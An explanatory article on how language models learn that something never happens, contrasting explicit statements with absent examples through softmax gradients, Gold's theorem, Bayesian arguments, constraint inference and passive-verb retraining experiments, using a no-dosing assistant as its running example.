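# How Language Models Learn What Never Happens: Explicit Statements and Missing Examples

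## What it means for a model to learn that something never happens

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Developers train it by adjusting its numerical weights, often billions of them, until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. That writing contains few of the sentences that nobody would write, and only scattered remarks about what is false, impossible or prohibited. A usable model still has to prefer well-formed sentences to broken ones, get facts right, and avoid conduct its developer has ruled out.

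A model can learn in two ways that something never happens. The training text may include an explicit statement of the limit, or the thing may be missing from places where one would expect it if it were possible or allowed. This absence is called indirect negative evidence. The two kinds of evidence teach different things, and a developer who wants a rule to hold has to decide how far to rely on each.

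The running example is an assistant that must never tell a user what dose of a medicine to take. It is a narrower version of an assistant that Meinke and Evans trained to refuse all medical advice (*Tell, Don't Show*, 2023).

### Four senses of "never"

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) points out that no language model gives a probability of zero to a string that breaks the rules of grammar, such as "The moons emerges". Nor should it, since users make mistakes and the model has to read them. A low probability doesn't prove that a sentence is ungrammatical either. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives the correct "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the incorrect "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. String probability depends both on how likely anyone is to express the message and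 on whether the sentence expresses it correctly. The fair test is therefore to compare a minimal pair, two sentences with the same message, one of which contains a single error. A model has learned the constraint if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

Asking the model whether a sentence is grammatical works less well. Hu and colleagues imagine a model trained on text that never contains the word "grammatical". It would handle sentence structure just as well but could not answer the question. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) instead uses probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. It trains them on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting probability.

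Whether a model has learned that a statement is false needs a different test, which is whether it answers questions correctly. "Charles Dickens wrote *The Origin of Species*" is good English and could easily turn up in a quiz as a wrong option. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), shows how question answering reduces to predicting words. After a question about who wrote the book, a good model should give "Charles" a high probability and then, with "Charles" in place, do the same for "Darwin". The first word alone would not distinguish Darwin from Dickens. One correct answer is weak evidence, because the model may answer differently if the question is reworded or a user confidently asserts the falsehood.

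Some events never happen because they are impossible. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) uses 70 sets of phrases that differ only in their endings. Chilling a drink using ice is probable, using snow is improbable, and using fire is physically impossible. The paper calls "chilling a drink using yesterday" inconceivable, because no possible world contains such an event. Logical impossibilities, such as an even number that is also odd, can't be imagined either. All of these are rare in text, but so are many possible events that happen not to have occurred, so a low probability for "fire" is weak evidence by itself that the model has learned the event is impossible. Comparing it with the probability of "snow" in the same phrase is more informative, as is testing whether the model answers correctly about cases it has not seen. The kind of text also matters, since a levitating feather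 is a good prediction in a fairy tale.

The dosing rule is an example of the last sense, the forbidden. "Take two tablets every six hours" is grammatical and may well be true, nothing in physics prevents anyone from saying it, and it is common on medicine packets. A model that gave it a low probability everywhere would be a poor model of text. The rule applies only to the assistant's own replies, so avoidance has to be measured in its behaviour, by sending the model many differently worded requests for doses and counting the replies that contain one. A correct answer to "Are you allowed to give doses?" does not establish avoidance, because the model may give a dose in the next reply. A low probability of giving a dose does not establish it either, because models usually choose their words by sampling. At a probability of one in a thousand per request, a million requests produce about a thousand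 doses.

### What next-token training does to a missing token

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given context the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z_j is the score of token j, its probability is

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with the context "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

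Training compares these probabilities with the token that comes next in the real text. The penalty, the cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. It is zero if the model was certain and right, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. No other token's probability appears in the formula. The others matter only through the softmax, and the effect is easiest to see by writing o for the observed token and expanding the loss:

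L = −log p_o = −z_o + log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The derivative of the first term with respect to the score z_j of a token j is −1 if j is the observed token and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the second term is exp(z_j) divided by the sum, which is p_j. So the gradient is p_j − 1 for the observed token and p_j for every other token. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) works through the softmax derivative behind this result step by step, and *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the gradient for the whole vocabulary as the predicted distribution minus the target distribution.

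Training moves each score against its gradient, which raises the observed token's score and lowers each other token's score in proportion to that token's own current probability.

Suppose a user has asked how much ibuprofen to take, and the vocabulary holds just three possible first words for the reply: "Sorry", which opens a refusal, "Sure", which opens an answer with a dose in it, and "Purple", which opens nothing sensible. Looking only at the first word is less crude than it seems. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) makes the same simplification, citing earlier work in which the first generated token largely determined whether a model refused. The training example begins with "Sorry". One update, with a step size of 1 applied directly to the scores, gives:

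| Token | Score before | Probability before | Gradient | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 2.00 | 0.468 | −0.532 | 2.53 | 0.693 |
| Sure | 2.00 | 0.468 | +0.468 | 1.53 | 0.255 |
| Purple | 0.00 | 0.063 | +0.063 | −0.06 | 0.052 |

"Sure" lost far more probability than "Purple" only because it started with more. The arithmetic doesn't distinguish a prohibited word from a nonsensical one. The updates also weaken as the word's probability falls. Ten updates leave "Sure" at about 4 per cent, and a hundred leave it at about 0.4 per cent.

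The scores of all the alternatives fall at every update, and so does their combined probability, but the probability of a single minor alternative can rise for a while. If the model starts with 94 per cent on "Sure", 5 on "Sorry" and 1 on "Purple", a small step towards "Sorry" lowers the probability of "Sure" so much that "Purple" rises slightly too.

However long a language model trains, the probability it gives to a token that never follows a particular context does not reach zero. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, considers the context "She is excellent at her role as a", where "doctor" or "lawyer" may come next but "run" will not. A perfect fit to the data would give "run" a probability of exactly zero, but the softmax only produces positive numbers, so no finite weights can achieve this. In the simplified linear models that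 Thrampoulidis analyses, gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights, and the probability of the missing tokens shrinks towards zero.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, note that some tokens are missing from such data because they are not valid continuations, while others are valid but did not happen to occur in the sample. The loss is the same in either case. Learning theory addresses how much a learner can properly conclude from a missing token.

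*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same process in terms of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model produces outputs and receives rewards for them. In these terms, cross-entropy gives the observed token a positive reward and every other token a reward of exactly zero. The other tokens' probabilities fall only because all the probabilities must add up to one. Reinforcement learning can instead give a particular output a negative reward, which discourages a dose much more directly.

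The three-word example also leaves out the fact that a real network computes the scores for different prompts from the same weights, so an update on one prompt changes the predictions on others. The formula in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* has a term for this effect, which links the prompt in the training example to any other prompt. This link matters a great deal for rules because a refusal about ibuprofen can carry over to paracetamol, and also to a harmless question about how to store either drug.

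### The stages of training

Developers apply this loss in several stages. In pretraining, the model predicts tokens in an enormous general collection of text, mostly from the web. Finetuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. In its most common form, supervised finetuning, the dataset consists of requests with suitable responses. Developers then train the model on preferences or rewards. The data for this stage include the unwanted behaviour, labelled as rejected. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a user asks how to embezzle money, and the data contain a refusal labelled as accepted and a reply labelled as rejected that starts explaining fake expense reports.

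Many developers now add midtraining between pretraining and finetuning, but the term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any intermediate phase that is shorter than pretraining and longer than finetuning, typically one that mixes general text with more specialised material such as code, mathematics or text formatted as instructions.

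The stages of training differ greatly in size. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data and intermediate versions for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and midtrained on 100 billion, less than 2 per cent as many. They then used 50 or 100 billion tokens to accustom the model to long documents, followed by supervised finetuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. For the larger model, the stages through long-document training took about 47 days and the later ones about nine. A developer can add a rule about doses at any of these stages, but the amount of competing text will vary greatly with the stage.

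### Statement, demonstration and absence

A model can be trained on a declarative statement of the rule, which is a sentence that describes it. For the dosing assistant, this might be a line in a document: "The assistant never tells users how much of a medicine to take." Meinke and Evans formatted their statements as plain text outside any conversation and had another model write 200 phrasings of each. Training on such a sentence raises the probability of each word given the words before it, such as "medicine" after "how much of a". It does not directly lower the probability of a dose in a reply to a user, because the sentence contains no user and no reply. Any effect on behaviour has to come through the weights that the two contexts share, and experiments are needed to find out whether there is one.

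A demonstration is a training example that shows the behaviour itself, such as a chat in which someone asks how much ibuprofen to take for a headache and the assistant declines and suggests a pharmacist. Training on this chat directly changes what the developer wants to change, which is the first word of the model's reply to a request for a dose. In the experiment by Meinke and Evans, every refusal began with "Sorry" and every helpful answer with "Sure", and the chats paired questions about an infected ear with questions about a broken chair. The helpful answers are needed because nothing in a dataset of refusals alone would teach the model to answer any question.

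A model might be trained on 50,000 chats about medicines in which the assistant explains side effects, storage and what to ask a doctor, but no reply contains a dose. Nobody has written down a rule against giving doses, and no reply refuses anything. Still, a dose would have been a natural continuation at many points, and at each one, training on the token that did appear made a dose slightly less likely.

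A model can learn from missing examples that something never happens only if its training data includes points where that thing could have appeared but didn't, because training computes a loss only at positions in the data. If a developer deletes every conversation about medicines to stop a model from giving doses, this also removes any answers that discuss medicines without giving doses. When a user then asks about ibuprofen, the model relies on what it learned in pretraining, including from the text of medicine packets.

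In practice the sources overlap. Every chat in which the assistant declines to give a dose is also a chat without a dose, so a researcher measuring the effect of missing examples alone has to keep explicit refusals out of the data.

A developer can also put the rule in the prompt. Jurafsky and Martin describe the system prompt, which is text placed before the user's message. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long and prohibits providing information useful for making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Using information in the prompt is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. Out-of-context learning means using information from training that isn't in the prompt.

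Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested this difference in *Taken out of context*. They finetuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including that a company named Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. Then they asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. To reply in German, the model must use both facts, neither of which is in the prompt. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, uses the related term "out-of-context reasoning" only for cases where the model reaches a conclusion by non-trivial steps that appear nowhere in the context. For example, a model might be asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and name the winner without writing anything out first.

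A model that learns the dosing rule from a statement in training has to take a step like this, because the statement is about "the assistant" and the model must apply it to the reply it is producing. Berglund and colleagues compare this to Brad Pitt waking with amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication. He knows the fact but won't look for the pills until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. The step is much easier when the rule is in the system prompt, so a test of whether training has instilled the rule has to leave it out of the prompt.

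## Theory: what a learner can infer from absence

English speakers accept "The meeting lasted one hour" but reject "One hour was lasted by the meeting". In *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, Leong and Linzen (2024) compare "last" with "defenestrate", which means to throw someone out of a window. Speakers accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer", although most have probably never heard "defenestrate" in the passive, because the verb is rare and only about one utterance in ten is passive. So never having heard "last" in the passive doesn't alone explain why speakers reject it. Linguists use the term Baker's paradox, after a 1979 paper, for the puzzle of how a learner separates forms that never occur because they are wrong from forms that have not occurred by chance.

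Speakers can't be born knowing the exceptions, because they differ between languages. The verb "have" sounds wrong in the passive in English ("A new car is had by John"), but its equivalent in Kinyarwanda can be passive. Parents don't teach the exceptions either. Boyd and Goldberg (2011), in *Learning What NOT to Say*, remark that few parents would tell a child not to say "the asleep boy", and that a child who says "Me loves you, Mommy" is likely to get a hug. Learners therefore have to infer the exceptions from patterns in what people do say.

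A model trained on chats without doses has the same problem. The chats very likely don't mention defenestration either, but only the doses are missing because of a rule.

### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked when any learner could solve such a problem. In Gold's setting a language is a set of strings. The learner knows a collection of possible languages and receives an endless sequence of strings from one of them. The strings can come in any order and can repeat, but every string in the language must appear at least once. After each string the learner guesses a language. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes.

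*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a short proof that, for many collections of languages, no learner can learn every language in the collection. The proof uses languages L1, L2, L3 and so on, each containing everything in the one before and something more, plus a language L∞ that contains every string found in any of them. The learner receives strings from L1 until it settles on L1, then strings from L2 until it settles on L2, and so on. If it changes its guess for ever, it has received a sequence from L∞ and never settled on L∞. If it stays on some Ln while receiving strings from the next language, it fails to learn that next language. If it guesses L∞ while all its strings still come from Ln, it can go on receiving strings from Ln for ever, and none of them will contradict the guess.

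That last case is the important one for prohibitions. If a learner's guess is too broad, no correct example will prove it wrong. For instance, the guess that an assistant may say anything, including doses, is consistent with every chat in which the assistant gives no dose.

The theorem depends on how the languages in the collection are nested, although people often misread it as a claim about complicated grammars. Johnson points out that the proof does not depend on the complexity of any individual language, and that any single language is trivially learnable by a learner that always guesses it. The proof also covers learners with biases and limited memories, so the theorem still applies to a learner with a general preference for narrow guesses.

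A learner can identify far more collections of languages if it also sees labelled examples of strings outside the language. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies this to false statements by language models. It treats the true statements as the language and asks whether a detector can eventually decide if a model ever produces anything outside it. The paper proves that this is exactly as hard as Gold's problem. The detector cannot succeed for most collections if it sees only true statements, but it can for every countable collection if it also sees false statements labelled as false.

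Producing only valid strings is easier than identifying exactly which strings are valid. *Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025) recounts a 2024 result by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that a learner can produce only valid strings in the limit, from correct examples alone, for every countable collection of languages. Such a learner can keep to a safe part of the language. Similarly, an assistant could avoid doses in every reply without having identified what its developer prohibited.

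### Why Gold's learner is too cautious

Clark and Lappin (2009), in *Another look at indirect negative evidence*, object that Gold requires success on every possible presentation of the data. They imagine a child who has heard thousands of sentences like "I am happy" and "He is happy" but never "He am happy". Even after trillions of sentences, Gold's learner cannot conclude that "He am happy" is ungrammatical, because an adversary might be withholding it on purpose, which ordinary speakers do not do.

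Assuming that sentences come at random is not enough. An adversary who may choose the probabilities can make a grammatical sentence as rare as it likes, and Dana Angluin showed in 1988 that the learner is then no better off than without the assumption. Clark and Lappin therefore break the inference into two steps. The first, from a count of zero to a low probability, is ordinary statistics. The second, from a low probability to "ungrammatical", needs a further assumption about how rare a grammatical sentence can be.

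That assumption needs a cut-off that varies with the sentence, for instance with its length and the frequency of its words. With a fixed cut-off, such as a minimum probability of one in a million, the language could contain only a limited number of grammatical sentences, in this case at most a million. The learner in effect estimates how often a sentence would occur if it were grammatical and compares that with how often it does occur.

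Absence is therefore informative only about things that would be frequent if they were allowed. This resolves Baker's paradox, at least in principle. "Last" is a common verb, so its passive would have appeared by now if it were acceptable, while "defenestrate" is so rare that its passive would be missing either way. Clark and Lappin don't present a learner that finds the right cut-offs, but they argue that suitable cut-offs must exist because children hear some ungrammatical sentences and learn the language anyway.

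### The Bayesian argument, with numbers

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called the prior, and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. *Learning the unlearnable* (Regier and Gahl, 2004) uses this method to answer a claim that children must be born knowing what "one" refers to in "I'll play with this red ball and you can play with that one". The word might mean "red ball" or just "ball". Since every red ball is a ball, no correct use of the sentence contradicts the broader reading.

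Regier and Gahl reply that if "one" had the broader meaning of any ball, it would sometimes refer to a blue ball, which never happens. With two colours in the world, each sighting of a red ball is twice as likely under "red ball" as under "ball". This follows from the size principle, which gives each observation a likelihood of 1/|H|, where |H| is the number of kinds of observation that hypothesis H allows. The narrowest hypothesis that fits the data therefore gains the most probability. Their model starts with four equally probable hypotheses, three of which allow either colour. Five sightings raise the probability of the correct one from 25 per cent to about 91. In recorded conversations, children heard a suitable sentence every 5.3 hours, so hearing five would take a few days.

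The same reasoning works for the passive. Suppose that if a verb allowed the passive, 10 per cent of its uses would be passive, and that uses are independent. The chance of n active uses in a row is then 0.9^n, compared with 1 if the verb doesn't allow the passive. A run of n active uses therefore favours "not allowed" by a factor of 1/0.9^n. Most transitive verbs do have a passive, so a sensible learner gives "not allowed" a low prior, which the last column below assumes is 1 per cent.

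| Active uses, no passive | Odds from the evidence | Probability of "not allowed" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 to 1 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 2.9 to 1 | 2.8% |
| 50 | 194 to 1 | 66% |
| 100 | about 37,600 to 1 | 99.7% |

A speaker who has met the verb "last" a hundred times, but never in the passive, can be nearly sure that it has no passive, but would learn almost nothing about the passive of "defenestrate" from meeting it only three times.

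The result is very sensitive to the assumed rate of passives and to errors in the data. If only 1 per cent of uses would be passive when the passive is allowed, it takes about 524 active uses instead of 50 to reach 194 to 1. Under a strict version of "not allowed", one passive refutes the hypothesis. If speakers instead produce a prohibited passive by mistake once in a thousand uses, 50 active uses favour "not allowed" by about 185 to 1, but 49 active uses and one passive favour it by less than 2 to 1. By the same arithmetic, a few doses left in a set of chats by mistake could undo much of what the rest of the set would teach.

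### Which absences count

A learner needs a way to estimate the expected rate. Boyd and Goldberg describe a proposal by the linguist Anatol Stefanowitsch to calculate it from overall frequencies. The verb "tell" can take two objects, as in "Dad told Sue something nice", but "say" cannot. In a corpus of 136,551 verbs, the two-object construction occurs 1,824 times and "say" occurs 3,333 times. If the two were independent, we would expect them to occur together 1,824 × 3,333 / 136,551 = 44.5 times. They never do, so the learner can infer that "say" can't be used in this construction.

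This method rules out too much. "Pray", "snore" and "swim" are common verbs that almost never take an object, yet people write "prayed her way through", "snoring his head off" and "swam his friends to the mainland", and readers accept all three. Entrenchment is the inference that a form is not allowed because a word often appears in other forms but never in that one. Boyd and Goldberg argue that it does not account for what makes an absence informative.

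Their alternative is statistical preemption. Learners come to avoid a form when they repeatedly hear a competing form used for the same purpose, where they might have expected the first. For example, hearing "The magician made the rabbit disappear" is evidence against "The magician disappeared the rabbit", because the speaker wanted to express that meaning and chose another way. Learners can't infer anything about "snoring his head off" from hearing "She snored", because the two serve different purposes. In an earlier experiment by Brooks and Tomasello, six- and seven-year-olds heard an invented verb in "The cow is chamming". Those who had also heard "Ernie's making the cow cham" were less than half as likely to say that Ernie "chammed the cow".

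Boyd and Goldberg tested preemption on adults with adjectives like "asleep", which sound odd before a noun. They invented adjectives of the same type, such as "ablim". After hearing "The pig that was ablim moved to the star", participants tended to avoid "the ablim pig", and they extended the avoidance to other invented adjectives of that type. When they instead heard "The fox that was ablim and proud of itself", they discounted it as evidence about "ablim". "Proud of itself" can't go before a noun, so that phrase was enough to explain the word order.

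For the dosing assistant, this means that chats without doses differ greatly in how much evidence they give that the assistant avoids stating doses. If a user asks how much ibuprofen to take and the reply recommends a pharmacist, the recommendation appears where a dose would be expected. A chat about where to store the tablets also contains no dose, but nobody would expect one there. Thousands of storage chats may therefore be weaker evidence than a few dozen chats in which the user asked for a dose and was referred to a pharmacist.

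### How the data came to be there

All these calculations assume that the examples are a fair sample of what is allowed. Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, call this strong sampling. Under weak sampling, someone picks examples arbitrarily and labels each one right or wrong, and the learner only has to predict the labels. A missing example then carries no information, because the person choosing might have left it out even if it is allowed.

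Hsu and Griffiths taught 22 adults a small artificial language with four verbs and three word orders. One verb appeared 18 times in one order and never in a second order that most of the other verbs allowed. All participants saw the same sentences and got the same information about which were grammatical. For half of them, a cartoon adult who was "always correct" spoke the grammatical sentences and a child who was always wrong spoke the ungrammatical ones. The other half guessed whether each sentence was grammatical and then got feedback.

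The participants who had listened to speakers overwhelmingly rejected the missing combination, while most of those who had classified sentences accepted it. Two further experiments, with 50 and 80 people, found the same difference. However, the listeners had heard incorrect sentences as well as correct ones, which weakens the evidence. In a version without the incorrect sentences, the difference was only marginally significant.

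The listeners in the original experiment also became too strict. They accepted a verb only about 70 per cent of the time in two orders they had heard the adult use, while the classifiers accepted it 100 per cent of the time. The classifiers mostly thought the missing combination was fine, but they used it in only 20 per cent of the sentences they produced with that verb. Their sentences followed the frequencies they had seen rather than their judgment of the grammar. Someone who saw only those sentences could easily have concluded that the classifiers had learned a rule against the combination.

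### From sentences to conduct

Robotics researchers have worked out the same inference for behaviour. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a model of how an agent would act without any special restrictions. They call it the nominal model. It includes the agent's goal, such as reaching a destination by a short route, and gives a path ξ with total reward R(ξ) the probability

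P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

where Z adds up exp(R) over all possible paths. Good paths are likely, and worse ones happen sometimes.

If a constraint rules out paths with a combined probability of q, Z is multiplied by 1 − q and every remaining path becomes 1/(1 − q) times as likely. For N demonstrations that all respect the constraint, the evidence in its favour is therefore 1/(1 − q)^N. This is the same formula as for the passive, with q in place of 10 per cent.

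Suppose 60 per cent of unconstrained agents would take a shortcut across a lawn. The chance that 20 of them in a row would avoid it is 0.4^20, or about 1 in 91 million, so if 20 agents all avoid it, something is almost certainly keeping them off the grass. Twenty chats without a dose are equally strong evidence of a constraint if an unconstrained assistant would have given one 60 per cent of the time. If the chats are about storage and an unconstrained assistant would have given a dose only 2 per cent of the time, 20 chats without one favour a constraint by only 1.5 to 1, and it would take about 900 to provide evidence as strong as in the lawn example.

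Scobee and Sastry tried the method on a simulated grid of 9 by 9 squares. From 100 demonstrations, it recovered all the true constraints except a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which few demonstrations would have included anyway because the goal lay to the right. They also recorded people crossing an empty floor to obtain the nominal model, then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also inferred three constraints that didn't exist.

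A more serious difficulty is that likelihood alone always favours the stricter of two constraints, provided that no demonstration violates either. If no chat in the training set gives a dose and none happens to mention pets, "no doses and no pets" fits better than "no doses". In the extreme, the best explanation of any dataset is that everything the agent didn't do was forbidden. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only simple constraints, adding them one at a time, and stopping when a new one improves the fit too little. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lax stopping rule, the method still inferred many false constraints. So the size principle, which kept the child from reading "one" too broadly, has to be balanced by the prior.

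The method also depends heavily on its nominal model. It attributes every large gap between the model's predictions and the agents' behavior to a prohibition. If the chats came from a service whose users already had their doses on a prescription, doses would be missing because users had no need to ask, but the method would still infer a ban. It doesn't tolerate violations either, so a single demonstration that crosses the lawn rules out a ban on crossing it. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extend the approach to situations where chance affects the outcome. They estimate the agent's tolerance for risk as well as the constraints, because a driver who stays far from a cliff on an icy road may be careful rather than forbidden to go near it.

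### What people leave out

Ordinary text is also a problematic source of such evidence because people don't mention things in proportion to how common they are. In about a trillion words of web text, Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" appeared about 15 times as often as "was on time". A program that collected general facts from a different set of texts found almost a million instances of people having eyes and fewer than 1,600 of people having a spleen.

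Gordon and Van Durme explain this partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should be as informative as necessary and no more. People therefore rarely mention that a man has two legs. Writers also prefer what is interesting, so they mention murder more often than breathing. Some knowledge hardly ever appears in writing, such as the fact that a solid object can't be in two places at once or that people can't walk through walls.

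So something may be missing from the text a learner sees because it's obvious or because it's impossible. A large collection of pharmacy chats might contain no advice to open the packet before taking the tablet, because everyone knows to do that; no suggestion to put the tablet in an ear, because that would be absurd; and no doses, because a rule forbids stating them. All three have a count of zero, so counting alone can't distinguish the reasons. In Clark and Lappin's terms, a learner has the wrong cut-off if it assumes that people would mention opening the packet whenever it was necessary.

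A learner can tell some of these cases apart because obvious facts show up indirectly, in what a sentence takes for granted. Gordon and Van Durme note that "Both my legs hurt" reveals that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" that dropped glasses often do break. Impossible events are much less likely to leave such traces. A learner that can use these clues should be able to correct part of the bias, and Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that language models do. The models gave better estimates than the raw text for ordinary things that people seldom mention, but they overestimated very rare events, making the text's bias worse.

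### Does this apply to gradient descent?

Nobody tells a language model to reason about missing sentences, but the theory's account of sampling fairly clearly applies to one. Hsu and Griffiths count as a strong sampler any learner that assumes its input comes from an underlying distribution and tries to capture it, and next-token training fits a distribution to its input. *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning* puts the contrast in machine learning terms, where a generative learner models how sentences arise and a discriminative learner only sorts them. A language model is generative in this sense.

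Human participants changed their assumption when the task changed, but the next-token loss does not adjust for why examples are missing. If a developer removes all chats about children's medicines for legal reasons, leaving chats about adult medicines, training lowers the probability of mentioning children in the contexts that remain, just as it would if there were a rule against mentioning them.

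It is less clear whether training weighs the evidence as Bayes' rule prescribes. The total loss over a dataset is the negative log-likelihood, so a Bayesian would give each setting of the weights a probability proportional to its prior times exp(−loss). *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) judges it "likely false" that training draws real networks from exactly this distribution. A variant of gradient descent with added noise would do so in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time, and ordinary stochastic gradient descent also departs from the Bayesian answer at small scales.

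Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, argue for a looser correspondence. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material and find that, with reasonable settings, the network ends up distributed roughly according to a tempered posterior over the solutions training can still reach. Tempering raises the likelihood to some power, so at a power of one half, odds of 194 to 1 would become about 14 to 1. The evidence would still favor the same hypothesis, but how strongly depends on the details of training. Their result applies to a local steady state, and a large language model may stop training well before it reaches one.

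A Bayesian learner who reads the same 50 sentences ten times still has 50 pieces of evidence, but gradient descent lowers the score of the missing passive on every pass. A developer who repeats a small set of chats can therefore make a model avoid what those chats leave out much more strongly than the data justify.

The arithmetic for the passive also compared two separate hypotheses, "allowed" and "not allowed", but nothing in next-token training requires a network to represent either. A closer analogy may be a learner that only estimates a rate. Suppose it starts with an estimate, based on other verbs, that 10 per cent of a verb's uses are passive, and gives that estimate the weight of ten earlier uses. After n active uses and no passive, its estimate is 1/(10 + n), which is 8 per cent after two uses, under 2 per cent after 50 and about 0.1 per cent after a thousand. Such a learner correctly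 treats "last" and "defenestrate" differently without ever classifying anything as forbidden.

*Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules* (2023), an earlier paper by Leong and Linzen, adopts a graded hypothesis of this kind, in which a verb's passives become less acceptable the rarer they are relative to its actives. A learner that works this way can tolerate a few errors in the data. It is less suited to learning prohibitions, because a low rate learned from one set of contexts need not carry over to another, whereas a learner that had inferred a rule would have a reason to apply it everywhere. To test how closely real networks follow the hypothesis, Leong and Linzen changed how often particular verbs appeared in the passive in a model's training text.

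## Retraining on edited text: how absence teaches grammatical limits

Leong and Linzen trained language models on ordinary text, then edited the text to make certain passives scarce and trained new models from scratch on the result. The architecture, the training procedure and nearly all of the text stayed the same, so any consistent difference between the two sets of models has to come from the edit. Nobody could run this experiment on a child, because experimenters can't control the English a child hears.

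The models were small, with the design of GPT-2 and 117 million weights. Each took about two days to train on 100 million words of web text, roughly as many words as an English speaker has heard by adolescence. Leong and Linzen trained five models on each version of the text, starting from different random weights, to separate the effect of an edit from luck.

### The passive drop

To find out which passives people reject, and how strongly, Leong and Linzen asked 84 Americans to rate active and passive sentences from 0 to 100. They excluded 24 who did badly on control sentences. The passive drop is the rating of an active sentence minus the rating of its passive version. Since the two sentences share nearly all their words, the subtraction cancels out the effect of a rare or awkward word.

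Verbs of duration, such as "last" and "take", dropped by an average of 61.9 points, while ordinary verbs like "hit" and "wash" dropped by 8.9. Linguists had also listed "emit" and "discharge" among the verbs that resist the passive, but their group dropped by only 8.4. The ratings fell along a continuous range, with no clear line between allowed and disallowed.

A model's score for a sentence is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to the words, and its passive drop is the active score minus the passive score. Across 28 verbs, the models' drops matched the human ones closely, with a correlation of about 0.9. For individual sentence pairs the correlation was 0.65, although agreement between people would have allowed a correlation as high as 0.93. A simpler program, which predicts each word from counts of two- and three-word sequences, reached a correlation of 0.68 with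 the human drops across verbs. The rarity of "was lasted by" is therefore enough to explain part of the match, but the networks had clearly learned something else too.

The match was much weaker, at 0.42, on a set of 475 verbs from an earlier study, though the human ratings in that study were also less reliable. The ordinary verbs in the main test were all common, so the models had probably read many of their passives. We therefore can't tell from the main test whether the models would accept the passive of a rare verb like "defenestrate".

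### Taking the passives away

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules*, found only a weak correlation (0.212) between a model's passive drop for a verb and the verb's ratio of active to passive uses in the training text. Even a strong correlation would not have shown the cause, because a verb's meaning could make its passive both rare and unacceptable.

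The retraining experiment changed the ratio directly. Leong and Linzen took four ordinary verbs ("carry", "drop", "hit" and "push") and deleted passive sentences until each verb had the same ratio as one of three resistant verbs ("last", "cost" and "resemble"). "Last" had 723 active uses with an object and four passive ones, and even those four seem to be mistakes by the software that labelled the sentences, such as "It's lasted 75 years". For "drop", the edits came out as follows:

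| Ratio copied from | Active uses of "drop" | Passive uses of "drop" | Actives per passive | Rise expected from counting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited text | 3,279 | 1,146 | 2.9 | – |
| last | 3,253 | 18 | 181 | 4.1 |
| cost | 3,147 | 16 | 197 | 4.2 |
| resemble | 2,746 | 2 | 1,373 | 6.2 |

The last column is the natural logarithm of the change in the ratio. It roughly estimates how much the passive drop would rise in a model that only counted how often each verb appears in each form.

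The passive drop of the edited verb rose by 2 to 4 points in all twelve pairings, while the other verbs showed no significant change. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the passive became roughly 7 to 55 times less probable relative to the active. Scarcity of a verb's passives therefore causes resistance to the passive, and only for that verb.

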